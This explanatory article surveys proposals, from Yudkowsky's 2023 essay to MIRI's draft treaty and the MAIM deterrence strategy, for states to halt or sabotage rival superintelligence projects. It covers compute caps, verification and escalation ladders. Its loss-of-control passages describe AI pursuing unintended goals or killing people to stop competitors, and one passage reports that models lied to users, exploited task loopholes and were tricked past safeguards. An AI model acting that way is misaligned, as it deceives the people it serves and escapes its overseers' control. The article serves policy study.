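# Proposals to treat rival superintelligence projects as intolerable, and how they were received

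## What it means to declare a rival's AI project intolerable

Since 2023 several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that governments announce in advance that they will disable AI projects that threaten to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The proposals differ over who should make the announcement, which projects it should cover and how much force should back it. Two of them have shaped most of the debate. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a worldwide halt to large-scale AI training, with airstrikes on data centres that broke it, in the *TIME* essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). Two years later *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a standoff in which rival states deter one another's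 bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

### The thing under threat

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a long computation in which specialised chips pass huge amounts of data through a network and adjust its numerical settings, called weights, until the network performs well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. An AI data centre is a building that holds the chips, often many thousands of them, with their power supply and cooling.

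*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would prohibit any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so developers had already exceeded the proposed ceiling. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

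The idea of disabling a project makes sense only because projects depend on hardware. A state can look for a building full of chips and try to break it with malware or a missile. Algorithms are harder to target. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, Yudkowsky wanted the legal ceiling on computation to fall over the years, and Scher and colleagues would restrict some kinds of research as well as the chips.

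Many writers use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that performs at about human level across a wide range of tasks. AGI matters to this debate mainly because of what it might lead to. If AI systems could do AI research without human help, each generation could design the next, a process Hendrycks and colleagues call intelligence recursion. Scher and colleagues think this loop might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. They would therefore stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because a state that waited for superintelligence itself might act too late.

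### Domination and loss of control

One of the two fears behind the proposals is that a rival will succeed. A state with sole command of a superintelligence might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over every other state, including nuclear powers. This assumes, among other things, that one state gets there well ahead of the others and can turn its lead into usable power. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, doubts that the lead would automatically become power. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a tolerable cost. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that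 AGI would let any state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

A government may act on the fear of domination even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, a deterrence specialist who contributed to the same volume, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If they think a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike, they may attack to prevent it, whether or not such a strike is technically possible.

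The other fear is that a project fails through loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop it. For a superintelligence, the feared result is human extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that engineers do not write a model's goals directly. Training shapes the weights, and no one can yet read the weights well enough to know what the model will pursue in a situation unlike its training. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals might kill people on purpose, to keep them from building a competing system, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences as evidence that this worry is widespread. In it, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. The survey measures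 opinion, which is a weak guide to a technology that does not exist. Yudkowsky is far more certain and expects everyone to die if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions.

These fears call for different declarations. A government that fears domination cares who builds superintelligence. It might declare that it will not let a particular rival build it first, while continuing its own project. It could in principle accept a settlement in which the rival shared the technology or both sides advanced together.

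A government that fears loss of control has no reason to care which country runs the data centre. Its declaration has to cover everyone, including itself, and a rival's promise to share the technology would not reassure it. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wrote that China must be able to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

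Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to interfere when a rival races ahead, because the rival may either gain control of a superintelligence or lose control of it. Invoking both fears widens the range of governments that might threaten to interfere. It also makes the threat awkward for a government with its own project, because rivals can make the same case against its data centres.

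### Red lines, prevention and pre-emption

A red line is an act that a state says in advance it will not tolerate and will answer with force or other harm. In AI policy, the phrase is used more loosely, and the response may come from a company or a regulator. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports what researchers said when asked about red lines for AI systems that do research on their own. They disagreed about whether such lines are a good way to govern the technology, and even supporters expected trouble in drawing them. One participant said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

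The draft treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, for example, is precise, and inspectors could check it, but Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. The red line "No intelligence recursion" comes much closer to the actual worry, but it is hard to say on what day AI research in a laboratory became fully autonomous, especially from another country. A second interviewee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly describes the trade-off in choosing a precise one.

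If a rival crosses the line and the threatening state uses force, the attack may be pre-emptive or preventive, depending on its timing. A pre-emptive attack aims to stop a blow the attacker believes is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians disagree about how close Egypt was to attacking. A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that may arise later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

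An attack on a half-built data centre would be preventive, like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, because the threat is not yet imminent. The classification is less clear near the end of a training run that the attacker expects to yield an uncontrollable system, because the attacker could regard completion of the run as the blow itself and call the attack preemptive. Writers in this debate often pass over the distinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues use both words without defining either.

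### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it look unwise, and strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, if an air force rings its bases with anti-aircraft missiles, an enemy who expects to lose his bombers before they reach the runway may not send them. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response, even if the act succeeds. For example, a country that cannot defend a border province may warn its neighbour that it will answer an invasion with missile strikes on the neighbour's power stations. The neighbour may then decide that the province is not worth the damage, even though the invasion might succeed.

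A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project deters mostly by denial, because the rival would spend its money and get no superintelligence. Threats of trade sanctions, or of an attack on something unconnected with the project, would deter by punishment.

The state that owns the data centre can use the same two methods, denial and punishment. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can harden, hide or duplicate its facilities, which is denial. It can threaten to retaliate, which is punishment, though this works badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Or it can make restraint attractive to the would-be attacker through openness or shared technology. The last also matters for red lines, because a threat deters only if the rival believes it will be left alone when it complies. A state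 that seems set on sabotage regardless gives its rival little reason to stop.

The best-known case of deterrence by punishment is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) dates the turn to MAD from the early 1960s, when much of the gap between the superpowers' arsenals had closed. The arrangement rests on a secure second strike, meaning weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that will survive an attack and can answer it. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic:

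$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

$V^*$ is how much a state must stand to gain before a first strike becomes worth attempting. The probability that the strike wipes out the enemy's arsenal is $\pi$, the damage from retaliation if it does not is $D$, and the loss from making the attempt is $I$. Suppose, for illustration, that $I$ is zero and $D$ is 100. The required gain is then 100 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, 900 if it has a 10% chance, and 9,900 if it has a 1% chance. As retaliation becomes certain, the required gain grows without limit, and both sides do better to wait.

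The superpowers thus had reason to preserve their mutual vulnerability. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, a precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. Whether an AI race has anything like this structure is disputed, since a state that loses may be unable to threaten a second strike.

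### Declarations, predictions and treaties

A declaration here means a public commitment by a government to respond in a certain way if another state does a certain thing. It needs no one else's consent. It can fail because rivals don't believe it, or because they cross the line and the government does nothing. The government need not publish its whole policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States write a detailed and largely classified policy for its own officials, and publish a short "declaratory posture" that is deliberately vaguer. That policy is meant to protect American AI systems from theft and sabotage, whereas the proposals to stop rivals threaten the rivals' own AI projects. Both kinds of declaration can be vague or precise, and Yudkowsky, unlike the research agenda, wanted allied nuclear powers to state explicitly what risks they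 would run.

A forecast that China would sabotage an American project on the brink of superintelligence, or the reverse, is a claim about how states behave. It commits no government to act, and it may be true even if no government ever announces a red line. Hendrycks and colleagues make such a forecast when they call deterrence by sabotage the default condition among AI powers. They also recommend that states clarify their escalation ladder, the ordered list of responses from the mildest to the most violent. Evidence for the forecast, such as past cases of states sabotaging dangerous projects, does not show that publishing the ladder is wise.

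A treaty places binding duties on every state that consents to it. It usually needs verification, meaning inspection or monitoring to check that states are complying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do this by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how their owners use them. Treaties and declarations can overlap. The draft also provides for disrupting superintelligence projects if other pressure fails, and for a country that never signed, that provision is a declaration by the signatories.

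Confusion among these categories has already had diplomatic effects. The CNAS report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It discusses sabotage, cyberattack and, as the most dangerous option, kinetic attack (physical force, such as missiles and bombs). The report studies these options but does not commit the American government to any of them. The technology site TechRadar nonetheless ran its account under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the report highly inflammatory in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* and warned that the report's ideas could become official policy, because many of the think tank's people have moved in and out of government. The report does contain passages about force, but a reader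 of either article could easily think that someone in authority had made a threat.

### The proposals by date

Some of these works propose to threaten rival projects. Others respond to that idea, or offer a different way to manage the same danger.

- **March 2023:** Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary.
- **March 2025:** Hendrycks and colleagues set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.
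- **May 2025:** MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" world as one possible future and judges its risks unacceptable.
- **September 2025:** In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI.
- **November 2025:** Scher and colleagues publish their draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence.
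- **April 2026:** Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, propose to lower the stakes of the race by making the American AI sector more resilient.
- **July 2026:** *AI Security Priorities* calls for an American strategy to deter attacks on the country's own AI projects.
- **August 2026:** CNAS recommends the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project.

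## A worldwide ban that states would enforce by force

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky refused to sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published the same day, he wrote that the letter was better than no moratorium but understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter was about AI that could compete with humans, but he was more worried about what would happen after AI became smarter than humans.

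### Why six months would not do

Yudkowsky first argues that developers are making AI systems more capable far faster than anyone is learning how the systems work or how to steer them, and he sees no plan for closing the gap. He wrote that the whole field would close tomorrow if AI had to meet the engineering standards of a road bridge.

At most, this shows that nobody can vouch for the safety of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence built under present conditions would kill everyone, also depends on the claim that most of the goals training might produce would lead it to destroy humanity. A researcher who accepts the complaint about engineering standards and doubts this further claim can conclude that catastrophe is possible but unlikely.

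Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that does not kill literally everyone, which is much less than perfect safety. But he also holds that if developers miss even that standard on the first attempt, nobody will be left to make a second, whereas engineers in other fields can learn from collapsed bridges and crashed aircraft.

Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. This is their answer to the objection that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people survive and learn from. They add that developers had not solved even the easier problems by 2025, when users could still trick leading models into ignoring their safeguards, and models still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks. Those failures are some evidence against optimism. It is harder to settle whether lessons from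 weak systems carry over to strong ones, because the decisive test would be to build a strong one.

More than sixty years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long, or thirty years. The analogy is loose, but if the work would be long and its length can't be known in advance, any fixed end date for a halt would be arbitrary.

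Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if companies took much more care than they do now. They doubt it because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it would be dangerous unless developers could already align or control them.

Because the danger does not depend on who builds the system, the halt has to be worldwide as well as long.

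### What the essay asks of states

Besides imposing the falling cap on training computation, governments would shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make international agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad. Yudkowsky refused to exempt governments and militaries. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where they talk or plan, but he would drop it if it complicated the ban.

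In its best-known passage, the essay argues that if intelligence reports show a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". It also calls on diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will accept some risk of such an exchange if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

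Vice's headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* conveys Yudkowsky's ranking but could leave readers thinking he wanted someone to use nuclear weapons. He proposed bombing a data center with conventional weapons and accepted that its owner might retaliate. His ranking depends on the assumption that some people would survive a nuclear war, whereas he expects nobody to survive superintelligence.

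Yudkowsky's threshold for an attack is in some ways more radical than the means of attack. He would have states act when a country builds a cluster, which may be years before anyone trains a dangerous system on it, so the attack would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. He does not say who would assess the intelligence reports, what warning the country would get, whether sanctions would come first, or what should happen when a signatory cheats. These omissions are understandable in a magazine essay, but a government would need answers before it could adopt the policy.

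### From a shutdown to an off switch

MIRI's Technical Governance Team began to supply them two years later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compared four courses the world might take. In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on much as they do now. In the "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In "Threat of Sabotage", rivals keep one another's progress slow by threatening to interfere. In "Off Switch and Halt", states jointly build the means to stop AI development and later use them. Barnett and Scher rated each course for four dangers, including lock-in, a lasting bad order such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

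| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, not the output of a model. They think the threat of sabotage carries less risk of losing control than a race does, because it slows everyone down, but as much danger of war as the American project. They also think it is stable only while rivals can see into and disrupt one another's projects. The "low" rating for war in the top row is somewhat doubtful. It is plausible once every important state has agreed to stop, but if one refuses and the coalition bombs its data centres, some of the danger that Yudkowsky openly accepted in 2023 returns.

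Barnett and Scher's "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt dangerous AI projects worldwide if they decided to. It is a smaller request than a shutdown because governments could build the machinery without committing to use it. A government that thinks extinction unlikely might still want it to counter terrorism or a destabilising rival. Barnett and Scher still want a halt, which might last decades, but they wrote that the political will for one did not exist and made preserving the option their main request.

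Yudkowsky had not softened his position by September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, as Scher and colleagues quote it, is that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding would lead to human extinction. Those conditions imply that a ban could end once the techniques and the understanding had improved enough.

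A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the book, called the request for a ban an obvious non-starter. The commenter argued that treaties on existing weapons were no precedent, because the great powers would have to give up the impressive systems before building any. Another agreed, and said they would want the United States to get nuclear weapons first if none existed, and would trust no deal against researching them because a rival might work in secret. Two blog comments are thin evidence of public opinion, but the second identifies the problem a treaty has to solve, which is that a government will stop only if it can check that the others have stopped.

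### The limits in the draft agreement

Much of the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to make such checking possible. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so under the draft anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

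The draft caps new training runs at $10^{24}$ operations and further training of existing models at $10^{23}$. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. No government could recall the released models, but it could try to limit how much people improved them.

Under the paper's fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100 chips, the most anyone may hold without monitoring, would need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations, the level at which monitoring of training begins, and about two years to reach $10^{24}$. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore run small experiments but would struggle to train a forbidden model.

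The draft sets its ceiling below the scale of some existing models because algorithms improve. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what took $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ at the start, and eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. The draft's research restrictions therefore cover any research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

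### How members would check one another

The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council that would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and register the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands if they admitted inspectors. The inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared computations to check the results. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

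A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to submit its code, estimate how much computation the run would use, and give the technical body supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Research is harder still to police, since researchers can hide more easily than buildings and a few people with common hardware might develop a different kind of AI. It helps that the leading companies' staff number only in the thousands. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and offering asylum to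 whistleblowers.

The scheme also rests on an August 2025 judgment that running existing models would not by itself do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If a model could do AI research well, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Scher and colleagues expect this control to require more invasive inspection and warn that checking how people use AI might become impossible as capabilities grow.

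### From a complaint to an airstrike

If American analysts suspected a member state of hiding a large cluster, the United States would notify that state, the council and the head of the technical body. The accused government would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation did not satisfy the United States, it could ask the council for a challenge inspection. If the council agreed, the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the council could demand more monitoring, require the state to surrender chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

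Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them against another member or a non-member if there is credible evidence that the target is pursuing, or is about to pursue, superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. They must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, they are a last resort after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate for it.

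The procedure works best against countries other than the United States and China. Both sit on the council, and a challenge inspection of either one needs its own consent. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both powers run their own verification and giving each all the information that the technical body collects. A member can also take a Protective Action without a vote. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and an attacker on the council could block a finding against itself if such findings require consensus.

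Between its two strongest members, the treaty ultimately relies on each one's own judgment and ability to disable the other's data centres. The authors seem comfortable with this. They want chips gathered into known facilities partly so that rivals could disable them more easily if necessary, and they expect this prospect to discourage cheating through deterrence by denial. They also mention, without adopting, kill switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters.

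### What changed after 2023

Yudkowsky wanted large clusters closed, whereas the draft would let them run under supervision, so people could keep using existing chatbots and developers could keep building medical tools and self-driving cars. Military data centres could have less intrusive inspections, but governments would still have to show that the centres were not being used for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for ending the ban might include years of demonstrated success in aligning AI systems, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring. Because they do not expect governments to sign all this at once, they sketch a path that begins with joint declarations and annual exchanges of information between Washington and Beijing.

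The rules on force changed too. In 2023 the trigger was a GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement. The draft requires evidence of a forbidden aim, and sets out what should normally precede an attack and when it must end. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a later essay, defends this approach in general terms, on the grounds that the violence behind the law in a well-functioning state is predictable and avoidable. The draft's procedures would make force between states somewhat predictable and avoidable in the same way.

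The trigger for using force may not have narrowed much in practice. Because the draft treats unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt at superintelligence, evidence of a large secret training run would also be evidence of that attempt. The proportionality requirement, rather than the trigger, would protect a small offender from a missile strike.

Yudkowsky explicitly raised the possibility of nuclear exchange, but the fifteen articles do not mention it. A footnote to the first article does compare the danger of one superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that signed the draft would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear-armed state, with little guidance from the text.

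### How much depends on the odds

Scher and colleagues also argue from a lower probability of disaster than Yudkowsky, who writes as someone nearly certain of it. They think disaster likely too, but they rest their public case on a 10% chance of extinction, an estimate they say many experts accept and a risk they consider unacceptable. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Others are far more optimistic, which raises the question of how much of the policy would still be justified if the chance were 1%.

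A rough calculation helps. Let $p$ be the chance that AI kills everyone if nobody enforces a ban, $r$ the share of that danger which enforcement removes, $N$ the world's population, $D$ the number of deaths in a nuclear war, and $q$ the chance that enforcement causes such a war. Counting only the lives of people now alive, enforcement saves more lives than it costs if

$$q < \frac{p\,r\,N}{D}$$

The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that enforcement could justify if $N$ is 8 billion and $D$ is, purely for illustration, 4 billion.

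| Chance of extinction without enforcement | If enforcement removes all of the danger | If enforcement removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.2% |

At 50%, with fully effective enforcement, even a certain nuclear war would be no worse than the alternative, which is close to Yudkowsky's ranking. At 1%, with enforcement that mostly buys time, the tolerable risk of nuclear war is one in 500. A strike on a country without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies might well stay below that, but it would be hard to be confident that bombing data centres in China or the United States would. So someone who accepts 1% could consistently support force against a weak state and oppose it against a strong one, but that would leave the policy with no way to stop the countries most likely to build superintelligence.

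The calculation leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a war with survivors might not. Someone who gives this difference great weight can justify running large risks of war even if the chance of extinction is 1%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about ethics rather than forecasts.

It also leaves out the lives that could be lost by delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.8 billion over a thirty-year halt. At a 1% chance of extinction, the halt would save at most 80 million lives in expectation. If the forbidden AI would have prevented one in twenty of those 1.8 billion deaths, perhaps through better medicine, the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevented. At a 10% chance, the AI would have to prevent nearly half of them. At 50%, the halt would save up to 4 billion lives in expectation, more than all the deaths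 in the period. No one knows what AI would do for medicine, but preventing one death in twenty is not an outlandish hope, so at a 1% risk the case for a thirty-year halt is weak unless future generations count for a great deal.

Scher and colleagues point out that governments already take stringent precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than 10% and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for strict regulation, even if the risk is only 1%. It is a weaker argument for airstrikes, because reactor safety rules do not normally risk a war.

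A government deciding whether to strike a rogue cluster would also need to estimate the danger from that cluster alone. The probabilities experts usually quote describe the danger from AI development as a whole, or from superintelligence if someone builds it. The danger from one cluster is smaller, because most clusters will never produce a superintelligence. If a superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a given cluster had a 2% chance of producing one, destroying that cluster would remove a 1% risk. Even a reader who shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism might therefore hesitate to bomb an unfinished data center.

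The best reply is that the coalition would be defending the whole ban. If it tolerates one cluster, other states may conclude that the ban won't be enforced and start to race, bringing back the dangers of unrestricted development. This is probably why Yudkowsky told governments to fear a breach of the moratorium rather than any particular machine. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the ban would collapse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived North Korea's withdrawal and its development of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think their ban could not survive a comparable failure, because a single superintelligence would be enough to cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

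## Deterrence by mutual sabotage

The draft treaty falls back on countries' ability to disable one another's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues had started from that ability eight months earlier, in March 2025. They argue that great powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects and will want to when a project looks like a bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and say governments should make it as orderly as they can, without waiting for a treaty.

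Their strategy combines MAIM with keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and making the United States more competitive in chips, military AI and the wider economy.

### Why a lead would invite an attack

The argument begins with intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research. Hendrycks illustrated it with rough numbers in an interview with the law scholar Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He estimated that OpenAI had about 200 researchers. If it had an AI that matched a world-class researcher, it might run 100,000 copies around the clock, each at 100 times human speed. Progress would not rise in proportion, since researchers also need chips for their experiments and copies of one system may tend to have the same ideas. But even a small fraction of a proportional increase would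 be a very large change.

Recursion makes a lead matter more. In 2025 Chinese developers were perhaps six months behind American ones, a gap that both governments could tolerate. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has speculated about AI systems that do a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old rate. A rival is therefore alarmed by the gap between the two countries' systems, which might become enormous during the recursion even if it looked harmless before.

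A state that kept control of the result could gain a strategic monopoly. Hendrycks mentions AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an effective missile defence. Either would weaken the other side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, add that the argument doesn't depend on any single weapon, because the leading state's main advantage would be its ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else. They also doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure Russia.

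If a state lost control of its superintelligence project, even its allies would be in danger. Recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, makes this more likely because humans would oversee very little of the work.

A rival therefore has a motive to interfere even if it doesn't know which will happen. This dilemma is central to the summary of the plan in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. It holds only if the project would produce superintelligence. The project might instead fail, or yield a system that is useful but not overwhelming, and a rival would have to decide whether to attack before it knew.

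The argument also requires that rivals be able to sabotage a project, and data centres are hard to protect. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that give off a great deal of heat, and no one can currently defend such buildings above ground against the most advanced missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling them and adding chips later would also be difficult. Rivals could still interfere during construction, or threaten something else that the state valued.

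Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have weak security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money it needed for the race.

A government that understood all this would expect rivals to disable its project before it was finished, and might not begin. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence without long treaty negotiations, because states need only recognise the position they are in. Even that demands a lot of leaders, who would have to take the possibility of recursion seriously, believe that their rivals do too, and judge that the rivals would accept the risks of an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to doubts on this point that agencies already spy on rivals and prepare disruptions when much less is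 at stake. That makes it plausible that the capability will exist, though a government can prepare an attack for years and never order it.

### The five rungs

The escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe has five rungs:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how close it is to something dangerous.
2. Covert sabotage, to slow or spoil the project without an open confrontation.
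3. Overt cyberattacks, to disrupt the project when secrecy no longer achieves enough, at the price of being seen to do it.
4. Kinetic attacks on data centres, to stop the project physically if everything milder has failed.
5. Broader hostilities, to put pressure on the rival by threatening things unconnected with AI, in the most dire circumstances.

The first four rungs work by denial and the fifth by punishment. A dispute that reached the fifth rung would have become an ordinary great-power crisis, with the usual dangers.

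*Superintelligence Strategy* describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview that Frazier and colleagues published. The paper therefore recommends that governments improve their espionage and their ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that they have options short of a missile strike. These intermediate steps are the biggest difference from Yudkowsky's essay, which goes directly from an intelligence report to an airstrike. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a mild intervention also shows a rival that others are alarmed and willing to go further, which gives the rival a chance to stop.

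### Measures to keep the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default but still calls on states to manage it. Most of its practical advice is about preventing the standoff from turning into a war by accident.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the major powers make the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance. A state that discovers a cyberattack on a data centre might otherwise mistake it for the start of a general war. If both sides already understand that such an attack is a response to a particular kind of AI project, the victim is more likely to interpret it correctly. The paper's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, and states are expected to refine that line through diplomacy as the technology changes.

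*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centres far from cities. This follows the nuclear strategists' principle of city avoidance, under which each side aims at the other's military bases and spares its population. A data centre that shares a city's electricity supply, or stands in a suburb, is hard to disable without harming the people nearby. An attack on a remote site would harm fewer civilians and put the victim's government under less pressure to retaliate on a large scale.

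Hendrycks and colleagues' most unusual recommendation is that states agree not to fortify their data centres. They model it on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the superpowers reassured each other by staying vulnerable. A superpower with a good missile shield might have been tempted to attack first, expecting to shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived. Its rival, seeing the shield go up, would have had reason to build more missiles or to strike before the shield was finished. Similarly, they argue, a deeply buried data centre would suggest that its owner meant to build superintelligence whatever anyone else thought, and even a rumour of one could cause alarm.

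An agreement to limit the defences of data centres would be hard for a government to accept. A missile shield only defends against missiles, but a data centre's defences also protect it from criminals, terrorists and attacks in an unrelated war, and a country that runs its banks and armed forces on AI will want that protection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile shields, lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

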